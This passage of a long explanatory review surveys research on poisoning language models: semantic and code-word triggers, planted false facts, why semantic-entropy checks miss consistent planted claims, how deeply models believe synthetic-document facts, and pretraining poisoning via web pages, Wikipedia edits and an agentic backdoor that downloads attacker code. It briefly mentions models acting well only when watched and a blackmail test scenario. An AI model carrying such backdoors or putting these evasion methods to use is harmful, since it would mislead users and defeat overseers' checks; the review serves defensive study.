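Clean examples about the trigger subject itself have a different effect, because they contradict the poisoned ones. If a model is trained on P poisoned and C clean answers to questions it can't tell apart, its loss is lowest when it gives the poisoned kind of answer with probability P/(P + C). An experiment by Yan and colleagues can test this formula, although they don't make the comparison themselves. They held the poisoned examples about Joe Biden at 0.5 per cent of the training data and added increasing numbers of neutral ones about him. Without the additions, 44.5 per cent of answers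 were negative, so the formula predicts that 44.5 × P/(P + C) per cent will be negative with them.

| Clean Biden examples per 100 poisoned ones | Negative answers predicted | Negative answers observed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29.7% | 29.0% |
| 100 | 22.3% | 21.5% |
| 150 | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| 200 | 14.8% | 13.0% |

The match is close, given that each observed figure has a standard error of two to three points. The planted line of code disappeared faster. With 200 clean Python examples per 100 poisoned ones, it appeared in 1.2 per cent of answers, although the formula predicts about 10 per cent. Yan and colleagues suggest that the line was hard to learn because it had nothing to do with the questions. A planted fact could follow either pattern.

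True statements about the subject in the clean data hinder an attacker who uses a semantic trigger, but they help one who uses a code word, because they teach the model to answer correctly whenever the word is missing. An obscure subject should also be easier to poison than a famous one. Yan and colleagues offer this as a possible reason why negative answers rose by 66 points for OpenAI, which was still a fairly new topic in 2023, and by only 22 for abortion.

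### Are semantic triggers stronger than code words?

Das and colleagues compared token and semantic triggers in over 1,000 evaluations, mainly on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. They tried two attacks with token triggers and three with semantic triggers, on the subjects of abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI. Poisoned examples made up 5, 33, 50 or 100 per cent of the training data. Another language model rated the negativity of each answer from 0 to 1, and the unmodified model scored 0.13.

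Averaged over subjects and amounts of poison, the token attacks scored between 0.17 and 0.22 when they aimed for negative answers. Virtual prompt injection scored 0.37 in its basic form and 0.48 in a variant whose training answers also included a normal reply. Das and colleagues conclude that semantic triggers are generally more effective for negative slants. They suggest that a token trigger mainly changes the weights connected to that token, while a semantic trigger changes the model more widely.

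Das and colleagues' data also fit a simpler explanation. The training answers for virtual prompt injection came from GPT-4, a much stronger model than Llama 2, which produced the answers for the other attacks. The semantic attack that used ordinary fine-tuning on Llama 2's own answers averaged 0.21, no better than the token attacks. The third semantic attack, which trained the model to prefer slanted answers over its original ones, scored between the other two, at 0.26 to 0.29. Das and colleagues give the difference in data quality as the likely reason for the strength of virtual prompt injection. This difference makes the comparison a weak test of whether the trigger type matters.

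None of the attacks made the model much more positive. The best score was 0.10, only 0.03 below the starting point. The model was already positive about all three subjects, so there was little room for change.

The scores measure how strong the slant is, not how well it stays within its subject. This matters most for the ordinary fine-tuning attack. When at least half of the training data were clean, it scored between 0.11 and 0.17, hardly different from the unmodified model. It reached 0.24 to 0.58 only when all the data were poisoned. With no clean examples, nothing in the training loss confined the slant to its subject, so the model may have become negative about other people and companies too. Das and colleagues checked general performance with MMLU, but a multiple-choice test can't show a change in tone.

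### Behaviour that spreads or hides without a planned trigger

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when training data contain a condition but no counterexamples. They fine-tuned 120 models, each under a single system prompt (an instruction that a developer places before the conversation). One of the four behaviours they trained was mentioning goblins in every answer. They then tested each model under other system prompts.

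A model that learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" also mentioned them under many other prompts, but when it learned the habit under some more unusual prompts, the habit mostly stayed there. Zhao and colleagues found that the further a prompt moved the model's internal state from its default before any fine-tuning, the less the behaviour spread, with correlations of 0.72 for a Qwen model and 0.59 for a Llama model. When they added a penalty for departing from the model's original behaviour, habits that would otherwise have spread widely stayed in the context where the model had learned them. The penalty therefore has much the same effect as the clean loss. If subjects work like system prompts, which Zhao and colleagues did not test, a backdoor tied to an everyday kind of question should spread to other questions more than one tied to an unusual kind.

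Mixed training data can also create a trigger by accident. Fine-tuning a model on narrowly bad examples, such as insecure computer code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Adding harmless examples seems to fix this, but *Conditional misalignment* (2026) finds that the bad behaviour often returns when a prompt contains cues from the original training data. Such a model passes the usual tests, as a backdoored model does, because the tests don't contain those cues.

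### Recognising the trigger and producing the answer

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the numbers, or activations, from the layer before. Several studies suggest that a backdoor has two parts, with early layers recognising the trigger and later ones producing the behaviour. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* reports that, in the model with the nine-token Latin phrase, the first 10 to 20 per cent of the layers combine the tokens into a single signal, which then travels separately from the model's ordinary language processing. Simple classifiers applied to the activations still identify the text as English well into the later layers, even though the output will be in French.

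*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), which studies the same family of models, emphasises instead that backdoors planted in pretraining may use a model's normal components. Both accounts can be true if the trigger's signal is separate but the model produces the French with the same components it always uses for French.

Iwahana and colleagues compared pairs of different triggers for compliance with harmful requests. They measured how each trigger changed the model's activations and how similar the two changes were, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. In the early layers the similarity varied widely. From the middle layers onwards it was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type, such as two odd strings, and 0.6 to 0.8 for some pairs of different types, such as an odd string and a writing style. They caution that similar outputs may account for part of this similarity.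 Lelle also found that the adapter's backdoor depended on the middle and later layers. Replacing the activations in one component there cut the trigger's success rate from 73 to 3 per cent.

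## Why does the false claim sound confident, and does the model believe it?

An answer can be confident in three ways. Its wording can be free of hedges, the model can give it a high probability compared with the alternatives, and the model can repeat it whenever someone asks the question again.

These three kinds of confidence don't always go together. The three birthdays that a model gave Kalai and colleagues were plainly worded but all different. Conversely, if every poisoned example said that "some analysts" count Dunmarrow Mills among the battery makers, the model would learn to produce that hedged sentence almost every time. A well-planted claim usually has all three, because training on one repeated claim affects wording, probability and agreement together.

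### How repetition produces confidence

The false claim sounds confident because the model learns its wording from the training examples. The loss counts every token of the target answer, so if no poisoned answer contains a hedge, training makes hedges less likely. The clean examples are mostly unhedged too, so the false claim has the same tone as the model's true answers.

The probability rises because the model sees the claim so often. In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) calculate how often this happens in an attack where every poisoned example has the same target text. If a tenth of 10,000 examples are poisoned and the model trains on the data three times, it sees the target 3,000 times and each clean answer only three times. They call the result "sequence lock", a long run of tokens that are each almost certain. In ordinary text, the probability drops wherever several continuations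 would be reasonable.

Their targets were fixed strings, such as a computer command or a web address. There are many ways to phrase a false fact, so any single sentence is less predictable. If each token in a 12-token sentence has a probability of 0.99, the model produces the whole sentence 89 per cent of the time, but at 0.9 per token it does so only 28 per cent. In AutoBackdoor, the poisoned answers had to share only the name McDonald's, so the name was probably much more predictable than the words around it.

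How often repeated answers agree depends on the total probability of the claim over all its phrasings. In the earlier toy model, a triggered question about battery suppliers produced the claim about Dunmarrow 98.2 per cent of the time. If someone asked it ten times, the probability that every answer would contain the claim is 0.982¹⁰, or 83 per cent. If the model were guessing among five equally likely answers, all ten would agree in only about one in two million sets of ten.

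### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use disagreement between answers as a warning sign. Their method asks the model the same question ten times and groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. The semantic entropy is

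H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the probability of group k. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, estimates pₖ simply as the share of the answers that fall in the group. Suppose a tester asks several models ten times each what Dunmarrow Mills makes.

| The ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Two each of batteries, paint, rope, soap and garden tools | ln 5, about 1.61 |
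| Nine of batteries, one of flour | 0.33 |
| Ten of batteries | 0 |
| Ten of flour | 0 |

The method flags the ordinary hallucination in the first row. The planted claim in the third row works every time and gets the same score as the truth in the last row, so the method treats it as reliable.

The method detects ordinary errors fairly well. Farquhar and colleagues measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. AUROC is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. Over 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, while an entropy based on the exact words, without grouping by meaning, averaged 0.69. But they designed the method for what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. They write that it does not help with consistent errors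 learned from false training data, and a planted claim is such an error.

Consistent errors are common even without an attacker. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that when all of a model's sampled answers to a question had the same meaning, the shared answer was wrong nearly half the time in some datasets. Semantic entropy is 0 for all these unanimous answers, right or wrong, so its AUROC on them is exactly 0.5. They propose a score based on logits, the raw numbers a model converts into probabilities. Logits tend to be larger on material the model saw often in training, and this score raised the AUROC on the unanimous answers to between 0.59 and 0.67. It would probably do less well on a planted claim, because the attacker has trained the model heavily on that claim.

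A strong association in the training data can have a similar effect by accident. For *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people and linked some of their attributes, such as birthplace, to their surnames, varying the strength of the link. They trained small models on some of these people and asked about others. The stronger the link, the worse every detector recognised the models' false answers. They also tested existing models, including GPT-5, on factual questions. When the names in a question and the model's answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles, the model rated itself as more confident and its ten answers to the question agreed more, even when it was wrong. Nobody had planted these errors and they had no trigger, so they show that repeated association alone can defeat a consistency check.

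After stating the planted claim, the model may also add other false details. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied long answers with several ordinary hallucinations. In four Qwen models, semantic entropy was about 30 per cent lower for false statements that directly followed another false statement than for the first in a series. The first error becomes part of the text that the model continues, so the model more easily produces errors that fit it. If the same happens after a planted claim, a detector could miss the added details, such as an invented factory or chief engineer, as well as the planted claim.

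One version of the method might catch some backdoors by accident. For long answers, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into separate claims, have a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sample three new answers to each question. Suppose the original answer lists Dunmarrow as a leading battery supplier, and the new question is "What does Dunmarrow Mills make?" If that question doesn't contain the trigger, the model outputs "flour" three times. All three answers disagree with the original claim, so the entropy is 0.56. If the new question mentions battery suppliers, the backdoor activates again and the entropy stays at 0. Farquhar and colleagues tested this version on biographies written by GPT-4, not on backdoored models.

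### A backdoor in the uncertainty itself

*Uncertainty is Fragile* (Zeng, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a backdoor that changes how sure a model appears without changing its answer. The models answered multiple-choice questions, mostly with six options. When the trigger was present, the model gave all the options nearly equal probabilities but kept its original choice slightly ahead. This puts the entropy near its maximum (ln 6, or about 1.79, for six options), so anyone who checked the model's uncertainty would distrust an answer that might well be right.

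With the simplest trigger, the attack success rate was 100 per cent in three models and 97 per cent in the fourth. This standard was easy to meet, because any rise in uncertainty counted as a success. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) lists two known defences against the attack. One deletes words that look out of place in the input, and the other removes some of the model's weights.

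Someone planting a false fact wants the model to sound confident instead, and later work suggests that this takes no special method. Zeng and colleagues had to add a loss term that pushed the probabilities towards equality, whereas the near-certain tokens in *ConfGuard* came from ordinary training on poisoned examples, with no loss term for uncertainty. In both cases, the attacker has changed the weights that produce the model's uncertainty, so that uncertainty is a poor check on those weights.

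### Confidence without belief

A model can be confident in a wrong answer while its weights still contain the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) chose questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then asked them again in slightly different settings, such as one where the user was a child who wanted help with a school project. The model now got some of them wrong. For each measure of certainty, the researchers set the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and 10 to 40 per cent of the wrong answers still scored above it. *HACK* (2025) accordingly classifies hallucinations by whether the model has the relevant knowledge and, separately, by how certain it is.

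A model that states a planted claim could believe it, or could produce it on cue while still encoding the truth. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice. They think this is probably a conditioned response, like an opossum playing dead, rather than an attempt to make Alice believe anything. But they find that a prompt can sometimes appear to change what a model believes, so a statement that looks like a lie may be an honest error. They suggest making small changes to the situation and checking which explanation fits the model's behaviour better.

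"Belief" in this research means roughly that a model acts as if a claim were true, in many situations and under pressure. It doesn't imply that the model has experiences or convictions.

### Measuring belief depth

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a set of tests. They grouped 24 false facts by plausibility and planted them, in most experiments one at a time in Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters.

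| Class | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing the model has seen |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Some news reports |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Specialist knowledge |
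| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

The researchers planted each fact in three ways. The first was a system prompt, the best of 20 persuasive versions written by another model. The second was mechanistic editing, which changes the weights that seem to store a fact. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), in which the model trains on many generated documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that all presuppose the claim. They used 40,000 documents for each fact, put a marker before each one, and mixed in the same number of ordinary web pages. Without the marker and the web pages, the model tended to bring up the fact in answers to unrelated questions.

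None of these facts had a backdoor trigger. The system prompt supplied false text while the model was running, and the other two methods planted falsehoods meant to apply in every context.

The first group of tests measured whether the model used the false fact when the prompt didn't mention it. For the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F, one task was to write the code for a smart oven. Other questions were about safety rules in bakeries or a rough estimate of a bakery's equipment budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. Prompted models and SDF models mostly answered as if the false facts were true, except for egregious ones. Mechanistic editing did poorly throughout.

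The second group challenged the claim. Slocum and colleagues told the model that someone had trained it on something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text based on the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, but SDF models mostly kept it and sometimes defended it with supporting details from their training. Longer reasoning made almost no difference in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, at least up to about 1,200 tokens. In one case the model noted that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F.

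The egregious facts were brittle. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Depending on the question, a single test could have suggested that the model believed the law or that it did not. The scores also exclude answers the judge found ambiguous.

The third group used truth probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true. Slocum and colleagues trained theirs on ordinary true and false statements, then applied them to the planted ones. For most facts outside the egregious class, the probes classified the planted claim as true and the real fact as false. Passing a standard probe is weak evidence of deep belief, however, because prompted models passed too, even though they abandoned their claims when challenged.

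In a stricter version of the test, they planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, including the planted ones. They tested each probe on a fact left out of its training. With SDF, the probes missed all the false facts about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. They caught the subtle and egregious ones. Slocum and colleagues warn that when a probe catches a false fact, it doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have picked up traces of that.

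Models trained on paraphrases of the same description were much less likely to apply the claim in new situations than models trained on varied documents. AutoBackdoor used at most 200 short question-and-answer pairs, which seem more likely to teach a model to give a response than to believe it.

SDF can also raise the probability a model gives to other false claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) asked models whether each of 24 invented things, such as a river or company, was real. The original model gave an average probability of 0.8 per cent, compared with 34 per cent across 25 SDF models, each trained on one false fact.

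### A belief that depends on the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger come closest to testing belief that depends on the input. They trained a single model to treat any text inside a particular tag in its prompt as true. The tag acts like a trigger, but the prompt also supplies the false claim, whereas an injected hallucination is already in the weights.

Sutradhar and Roger present the method as a tool for defensive research, not for deployed models. Safety researchers sometimes need a model to believe something false, for instance that it is not being tested, because it might otherwise behave well only while people are watching. SDF can do this but requires a new round of training for every set of facts. A model that accepts any fact in the tag would need only one round.

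To build it, the researchers generated documents about thousands of false facts and trained the model on each document with the false fact in the tag above the text. They added documents about true facts so the tag would not become a sign of falsehood. They also added ordinary questions where the tag was missing, empty or irrelevant, with the original model's answers as targets. These questions have the same role as the clean examples in a backdoor attack. When the researchers left the questions out, the model was much more likely to go along with false claims even without the tag.

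All the main tests used facts that the model had not seen in training. The "belief rate" is the share of answers that followed the false fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt as the source. On simple questions, the rate for the main model, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 facts, and each further tenfold increase in facts added about 0.1, bringing it to 0.86 after 10,000. In an appendix, the rate for answers that never mention the tag is about 0.54 after 100 facts, so the main figures may include some answers that do mention it.

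The test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably made them easier to accept. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate was about 0.16 after training on 100 facts and 0.6 after 4,000. A larger Qwen model, with 27 billion parameters, followed the false fact in about 90 per cent of its answers. At most 20 per cent of its answers did so without citing the prompt, so the model was mostly following the tag.

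Sutradhar and Roger then looked for signs that the model internally represented the claims as false, even though its output didn't say so. They used a Jacobian lens, which lists the output words that a middle layer's activations would most favour. At each layer they counted how many of the top ten words were terms like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. The table gives the average count just after the model read the fact in the tag.

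| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| SDF model, trained on this fact | False | 0.006 |
| SDF model, trained on a different fact | False | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned model | True | 0.010 |
| Prompt-conditioned model | False | 0.013 |

The prompt-conditioned model therefore showed almost no difference between true and false facts inside the tag. For a separate set of false statements in the system prompt, the trained models' count was 0.31 to 0.34 without the tag and 0.01 or less inside it. The original model's count was 1.74 without the tag and 1.46 inside it. So the training made the models less likely to register falsehoods in the system prompt even without the tag, and the tag removed most of the remaining response. This is the best evidence so far that a feature of the input can change how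 a model represents a claim as well as what it writes.

The models had more trouble maintaining the false claims when users pushed back. In one test the user asked whether a claim was accurate, questioned the answer, and then said that authoritative references stated the opposite. The original model maintained the false fact throughout in 0.6 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for the prompt-conditioned model. The remaining conversations include some in which the model rejected the claim from the start. Models trained by SDF on a single fact maintained it more often. The lens also failed to predict which facts the prompt-conditioned model would keep, with a correlation close to zero.

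A further round of training rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning the tag, and the share rose to 55 per cent. In this version, the model did tend to abandon facts with more falsity words more often. But Sutradhar and Roger point out that the reward might only have taught the model not to mention the tag. Their first attempts to use the method in safety tests also had little success. In a scenario that tempts a model to blackmail someone, telling it through the tag that the situation was real had no clear effect.

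One small model was given a tag stating that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When told that Apple's own history page gives Cupertino and 1976, it replied that the tag's version was correct and blamed the confusion on a 2006 rebranding that it had made up. The researchers drew this and the other sample answers from those already judged to show belief, so the samples don't indicate how often this happens.

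### Models that err on cue and still encode the truth

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) studied something much closer to a normal backdoor. They fine-tuned 96 models to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly when the name was "Alice". For example, when judging sums for Bob, a model learned to accept a result whose first digit was one too high.

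The researchers trained probes to recognise correct answers using only Alice's questions, then applied them to Bob's. In the middle layers, the probes usually still identified the correct answer even though the model's output was wrong. The best kind of probe recovered 89 per cent of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts. In a harder test, with probes trained on easy questions for Alice and tested on difficult ones for Bob, the gap ran from 0.53 to 0.87. The best probes recovered 75 per cent of it, reaching an AUROC of about 0.79.

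The trigger changed these models' answers but left much of their knowledge intact. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeats the experiments on a different type of network and describes the main difficulty as finding patterns that still hold for questions whose answers people can't check.

The training may have helped preserve the truth. Mallen and colleagues also taught each model to answer the same kinds of question correctly for Alice, so it had to keep track of the right answer. When an attacker uses a subject as the trigger, the training includes no matching correct answers unless the clean data happen to contain true statements about that subject. Without such statements, the model might lose the correct fact, especially if it had seen that fact only a few times before.

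### Recited or believed?

These experiments don't directly show what happens inside a model with an injected hallucination. "Quirky" models make errors that follow a rule instead of stating one chosen claim, the SDF facts have no trigger, and the facts in the tag come from the prompt. What follows is therefore an inference.

A model trained to make an absurd claim about a famous company probably recites the claim without believing it. The claim that McDonald's is a leading AI company contradicts much of what a model has learned about McDonald's, and AutoBackdoor trained its models only on short answers that included the name. If the models are only reciting, they would name McDonald's in a list of AI companies but could still point out the error when asked to check the list, and a truth probe would still classify the claim as false. The Apple example is a reason for caution, since that model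 defended an equally absurd claim. But its training had covered many false facts and had taught it to accept whatever was in the tag.

A model could come to believe a subtle false technical claim, such as that a common alloy weakens at a slightly lower temperature than it really does. The attacker would probably need to train it on many varied documents. Even then, the model might not fully believe the claim, because the strictest probes could still distinguish the subtle false facts that Slocum and colleagues planted from true ones.

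How absurd a claim is to a model also depends on what the model has already learned. It would be odd for a flour company to make batteries, but a model trained on very little text about Dunmarrow Mills has little basis for rejecting the claim that it does. In this respect, false claims about obscure companies resemble false news about events after the training data ended, which was the kind of claim SDF planted most deeply.

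A model that is only reciting a false claim may abandon it when the user asks for reasons, whereas a believed claim would also affect the model's calculations, advice and later decisions. But the trigger usually remains in the conversation during follow-up questions, so the model may keep repeating even a recited claim for a few of them. A better test would apply a truth probe to the same claim with and without the trigger. If the probe classified the claim as false both times, the model would probably be reciting it. If the probe classified it as true only when the trigger was present, the backdoor would have changed how the model represents the claim as well as its answer.

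## How could a false claim be put into a model?

AutoBackdoor controlled the fine-tuning, so it could add its poisoned examples directly to the training set. Outsiders lack that access, but anyone can publish text that a developer may later collect for training, and any user of a chatbot can vote on its answers. An attacker can also tamper with an adapter or a model's weights. This requires a copy of the file and some skill, and the attacker then has to get other people to use the result.

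### Web pages and pretraining

Most pretraining text comes from the public web, and there is too much of it to check by hand. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested what an attacker could do by controlling 0.1 per cent of a model's pretraining text. They trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, so the attacker controlled 100 million tokens. One of their attacks planted 50 false facts, such as Mont Blanc being taller than Mount Everest, and 50 product preferences, such as Citroën over Renault. The poisoned documents were short dialogues in which a user asked for the comparison and an assistant gave the attacker's answer.

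These claims had no trigger, so they could affect anyone who asked about the subject. The researchers then turned the models into chatbots in two steps, training them first on examples of good answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The false claims persisted. In one sample, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot states that Texas is slightly smaller than California and gives made-up areas for both. (Texas is over one and a half times as large.)

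The strength of the effect is less clear. For each comparison, Zhang and colleagues checked whether the model gave a higher probability to a sentence with the false answer than to one with the true answer. They describe the resulting bias as "consistent" for both facts and products, but they show its size only in charts. Their measure also counts the attack as a success when the false sentence is only slightly more probable, although the model might then state the truth nearly as often.

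The attack used 100 million tokens for 100 comparisons, or about a million tokens (roughly 750,000 words) each if they were shared equally. Zhang and colleagues tested smaller amounts only on a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish after a trigger, not on false claims. The gibberish backdoor still worked after chatbot training when the poison was 0.001 per cent of the data. Another of their backdoors, meant to make the chatbot comply with harmful requests, did not survive that training, so a result for one planted behaviour is weak evidence about another.

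Zhang and colleagues argue that a real attacker could control 0.1 per cent of a training set. Developers often train models on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, so a malicious edit only has to last until the next snapshot. Earlier research estimated that an attacker could alter at least 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia this way. Wikipedia supplied 4.3 per cent of the training text for OLMo, the open model that Zhang and colleagues copied, so such an attacker could control almost 0.3 per cent of that text. But altering that much of Wikipedia would mean changing about one word in fifteen across the encyclopedia, which people would surely notice.

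Attackers can get text into a training set in less conspicuous ways. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) examine public discussion features on websites, where an attacker can post without controlling the site. They also criticise earlier studies for ignoring the filtering between a web page and a finished training set. Their method, HalfLife, estimates how much malicious text would remain after crawling and filtering.

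### Are 250 documents enough?

Souly and colleagues found that an attacker might need far less text. In a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, they pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Every poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

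The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016 per cent. That is about 600 times smaller than the share Zhang and colleagues used for false facts.

Clean text probably failed to dilute the attack because none of it contained the trigger, so none of it contradicted the poison. True statements about a subject, however, weaken a semantic trigger, and a larger training set contains more such statements. A semantic trigger may therefore need more poisoned documents as the training set grows, though Souly and colleagues did not test this.

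The fine-tuning part of the study helps answer whether a small number of poisoned pairs would still work in a much larger set, which AutoBackdoor left open. For the backdoor that makes a Llama model comply with harmful requests, raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Again, the trigger was a particular string of words, and the backdoor did not make the model state a false fact.

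In its summary of the study, Anthropic warns that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours. It also argues that the attacker's main problem is getting any particular page into the training set, not the number of documents needed, because an attacker who could guarantee that one page was included could simply make it longer.

Souly and colleagues didn't check whether the gibberish backdoor would survive chatbot training. In a smaller experiment, they taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued its pretraining on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data.

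### The missing experiment

Zhang and colleagues planted false facts that did not depend on a trigger. Souly and colleagues did plant a trigger, but it was not used to make models state false facts. Neither study shows that an attacker can use pretraining to plant a false fact that appears only when a trigger is present.

The closest work since then is *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* by Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026). They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned, and then trained the models on clean data to work as agents that type commands into a computer. The planted behaviour was to issue a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's website. They used two triggers, a rare string and any file path containing the name of an AI company. Such a path could easily appear in that company's own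 work without the attacker doing anything.

After all the later training, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7 per cent of the test requests with the company name and 10.5 per cent of those with the rare string. A model that produced it on just 8 per cent of tries would score about 93 per cent by this measure. Hu and colleagues justify the measure by pointing out that an agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That reasoning doesn't apply to a false fact, because a person who asks a question usually reads one answer.

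The format of the poisoned documents had a large effect. Some were sample conversations in which the assistant answered the trigger with the command. Others stated the connection in ordinary prose as if it were established practice, for instance in a note about a software repair. With the company name as the trigger, the sample conversations reached 3.2 per cent and the prose reached 92.7 per cent. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns a response from the conversations, which later training can overwrite, but learns something more like a fact from the prose. If this is right, Zhang and colleagues may have underestimated how well false facts can persist, because their poisoned documents were all conversations.

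The prose also worked better in larger models. With the company name as the trigger, the rate rose from 13.1 per cent in the smallest model to 51.9 in the middle one and 92.7 in the largest. File paths that were not in the poisoned documents activated the backdoor as often as those that were, so the trigger was broader than a fixed phrase, though still narrower than a subject.

| Study | What the attack planted | Trigger | Poison in the training text | After later training |
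|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | False facts and product preferences | None | 100 million tokens | Persisted |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish | Fixed string | 1 million tokens | Persisted |
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | Fixed string | About 420,000 tokens (250 documents) | Not tested with chatbot training |
| Hu and colleagues | A harmful command | Company name in a file path | 100 million tokens | Persisted |

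Not all the amounts in the table are the minimum needed. Hu and colleagues tried less poison only with the rare string, and did a single training run for each amount. With 2,500 documents, a two-hundredth of the usual number, 1.4 per cent of requests made the model produce the command at least once in 32 tries. A model can be made to produce gibberish with 250 documents, but 2,500 barely planted a specific command.

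Hu and colleagues leave open whether behaviour that isn't a fixed string would last as well. A false fact is partly fixed, since the name "Dunmarrow Mills" is always the same but the sentences around it vary. A similar attack could probably plant one, because synthetic document fine-tuning also uses prose documents to make models treat false claims as true, but these experiments don't show this.

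The full title of *PermaFrost-Attack* (2026) refers to planting hidden triggers through pretraining, but the paper describes direct study at pretraining scale as "effectively infeasible" and instead fine-tunes existing models on safe and unsafe replies. It therefore doesn't show how text planted on the web would affect a model, and it doesn't study false facts.

### Updating an existing model

Developers also update finished models by training them on newer text, which is called continued pretraining. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) used this stage to replace facts that Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters had already learned. The training passages covered 52 subjects, in styles ranging from encyclopedia entries to forum posts. A set share of the passages gave a false answer without tying it to a trigger, for example that the tiger is the fastest-running animal.

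When 10 per cent of the passages were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 per cent of the time. This rose to 27 to 33 per cent when half the passages were false, and to over 55 per cent when at least 90 per cent were, with a peak of about 64 per cent in the largest model. (The abstract gives a rate of over 55 per cent for the whole range from 50 to 100 per cent false passages, which doesn't match these results.) Around 25 to 35 per cent of answers were unclear whatever the share of false passages, so the training mostly replaced right answers with wrong ones and did not make the models less sure.

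A model would often keep giving the right answer for many training steps and then suddenly switch. When all the passages were false, a visible shift came after about 1,000 steps. Churina and colleagues estimate this as about 100,000 tokens, and at their settings it can't have been more than about a million.

The training data contained only text about the chosen facts, so these percentages are shares of that text. A real update would consist mostly of text about other things. To reach 50 per cent for a famous fact, an attacker would have to write as much about it as everyone else in the new data combined. For a firm like Dunmarrow Mills, a few dozen web pages might be enough.

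Churina and colleagues found that the same amount of false text per fact produced larger shifts for common, concrete facts than for specialised ones. This goes against the idea that a model is easier to mislead about a subject it knows little about. An attacker who chose an obscure subject would have less true text to compete with, but might need to repeat the false claim more often.

The training also did some visible damage. Early on, the models defended their wrong answers coherently. One explained that helium has atomic number 4 because it has four protons, when it has two. After more than 1,000 steps, such explanations often broke down into loops and fragments. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell sharply, much more than after similar training without poison. A developer who ran this test would have reason to look more closely, although Churina and colleagues write that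 the attack does not degrade overall performance. They tested the models during and directly after the poisoning, with no further round of clean training.

Labelling a document as false may not fully protect a model that trains on it. Slocum and colleagues added clear disclaimers to their synthetic documents. The model identified the documents as untrustworthy when asked directly, but training on them still increased its belief in the false claim, although less than without the disclaimers. The model did not come to believe the claim when the researchers told it during training to pretend that the claim was true. These results don't show that fact-checks spread the errors they correct, because an article debunking a rumour is different from a false document with a warning attached.

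Continued pretraining can also install triggers. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) adds eight backdoors to Qwen and Llama models by placing a trigger partway through ordinary web text and following it with the planted behaviour. The researchers controlled the training data, but an outsider would first have to get the altered text into the developer's dataset.

### Votes from users

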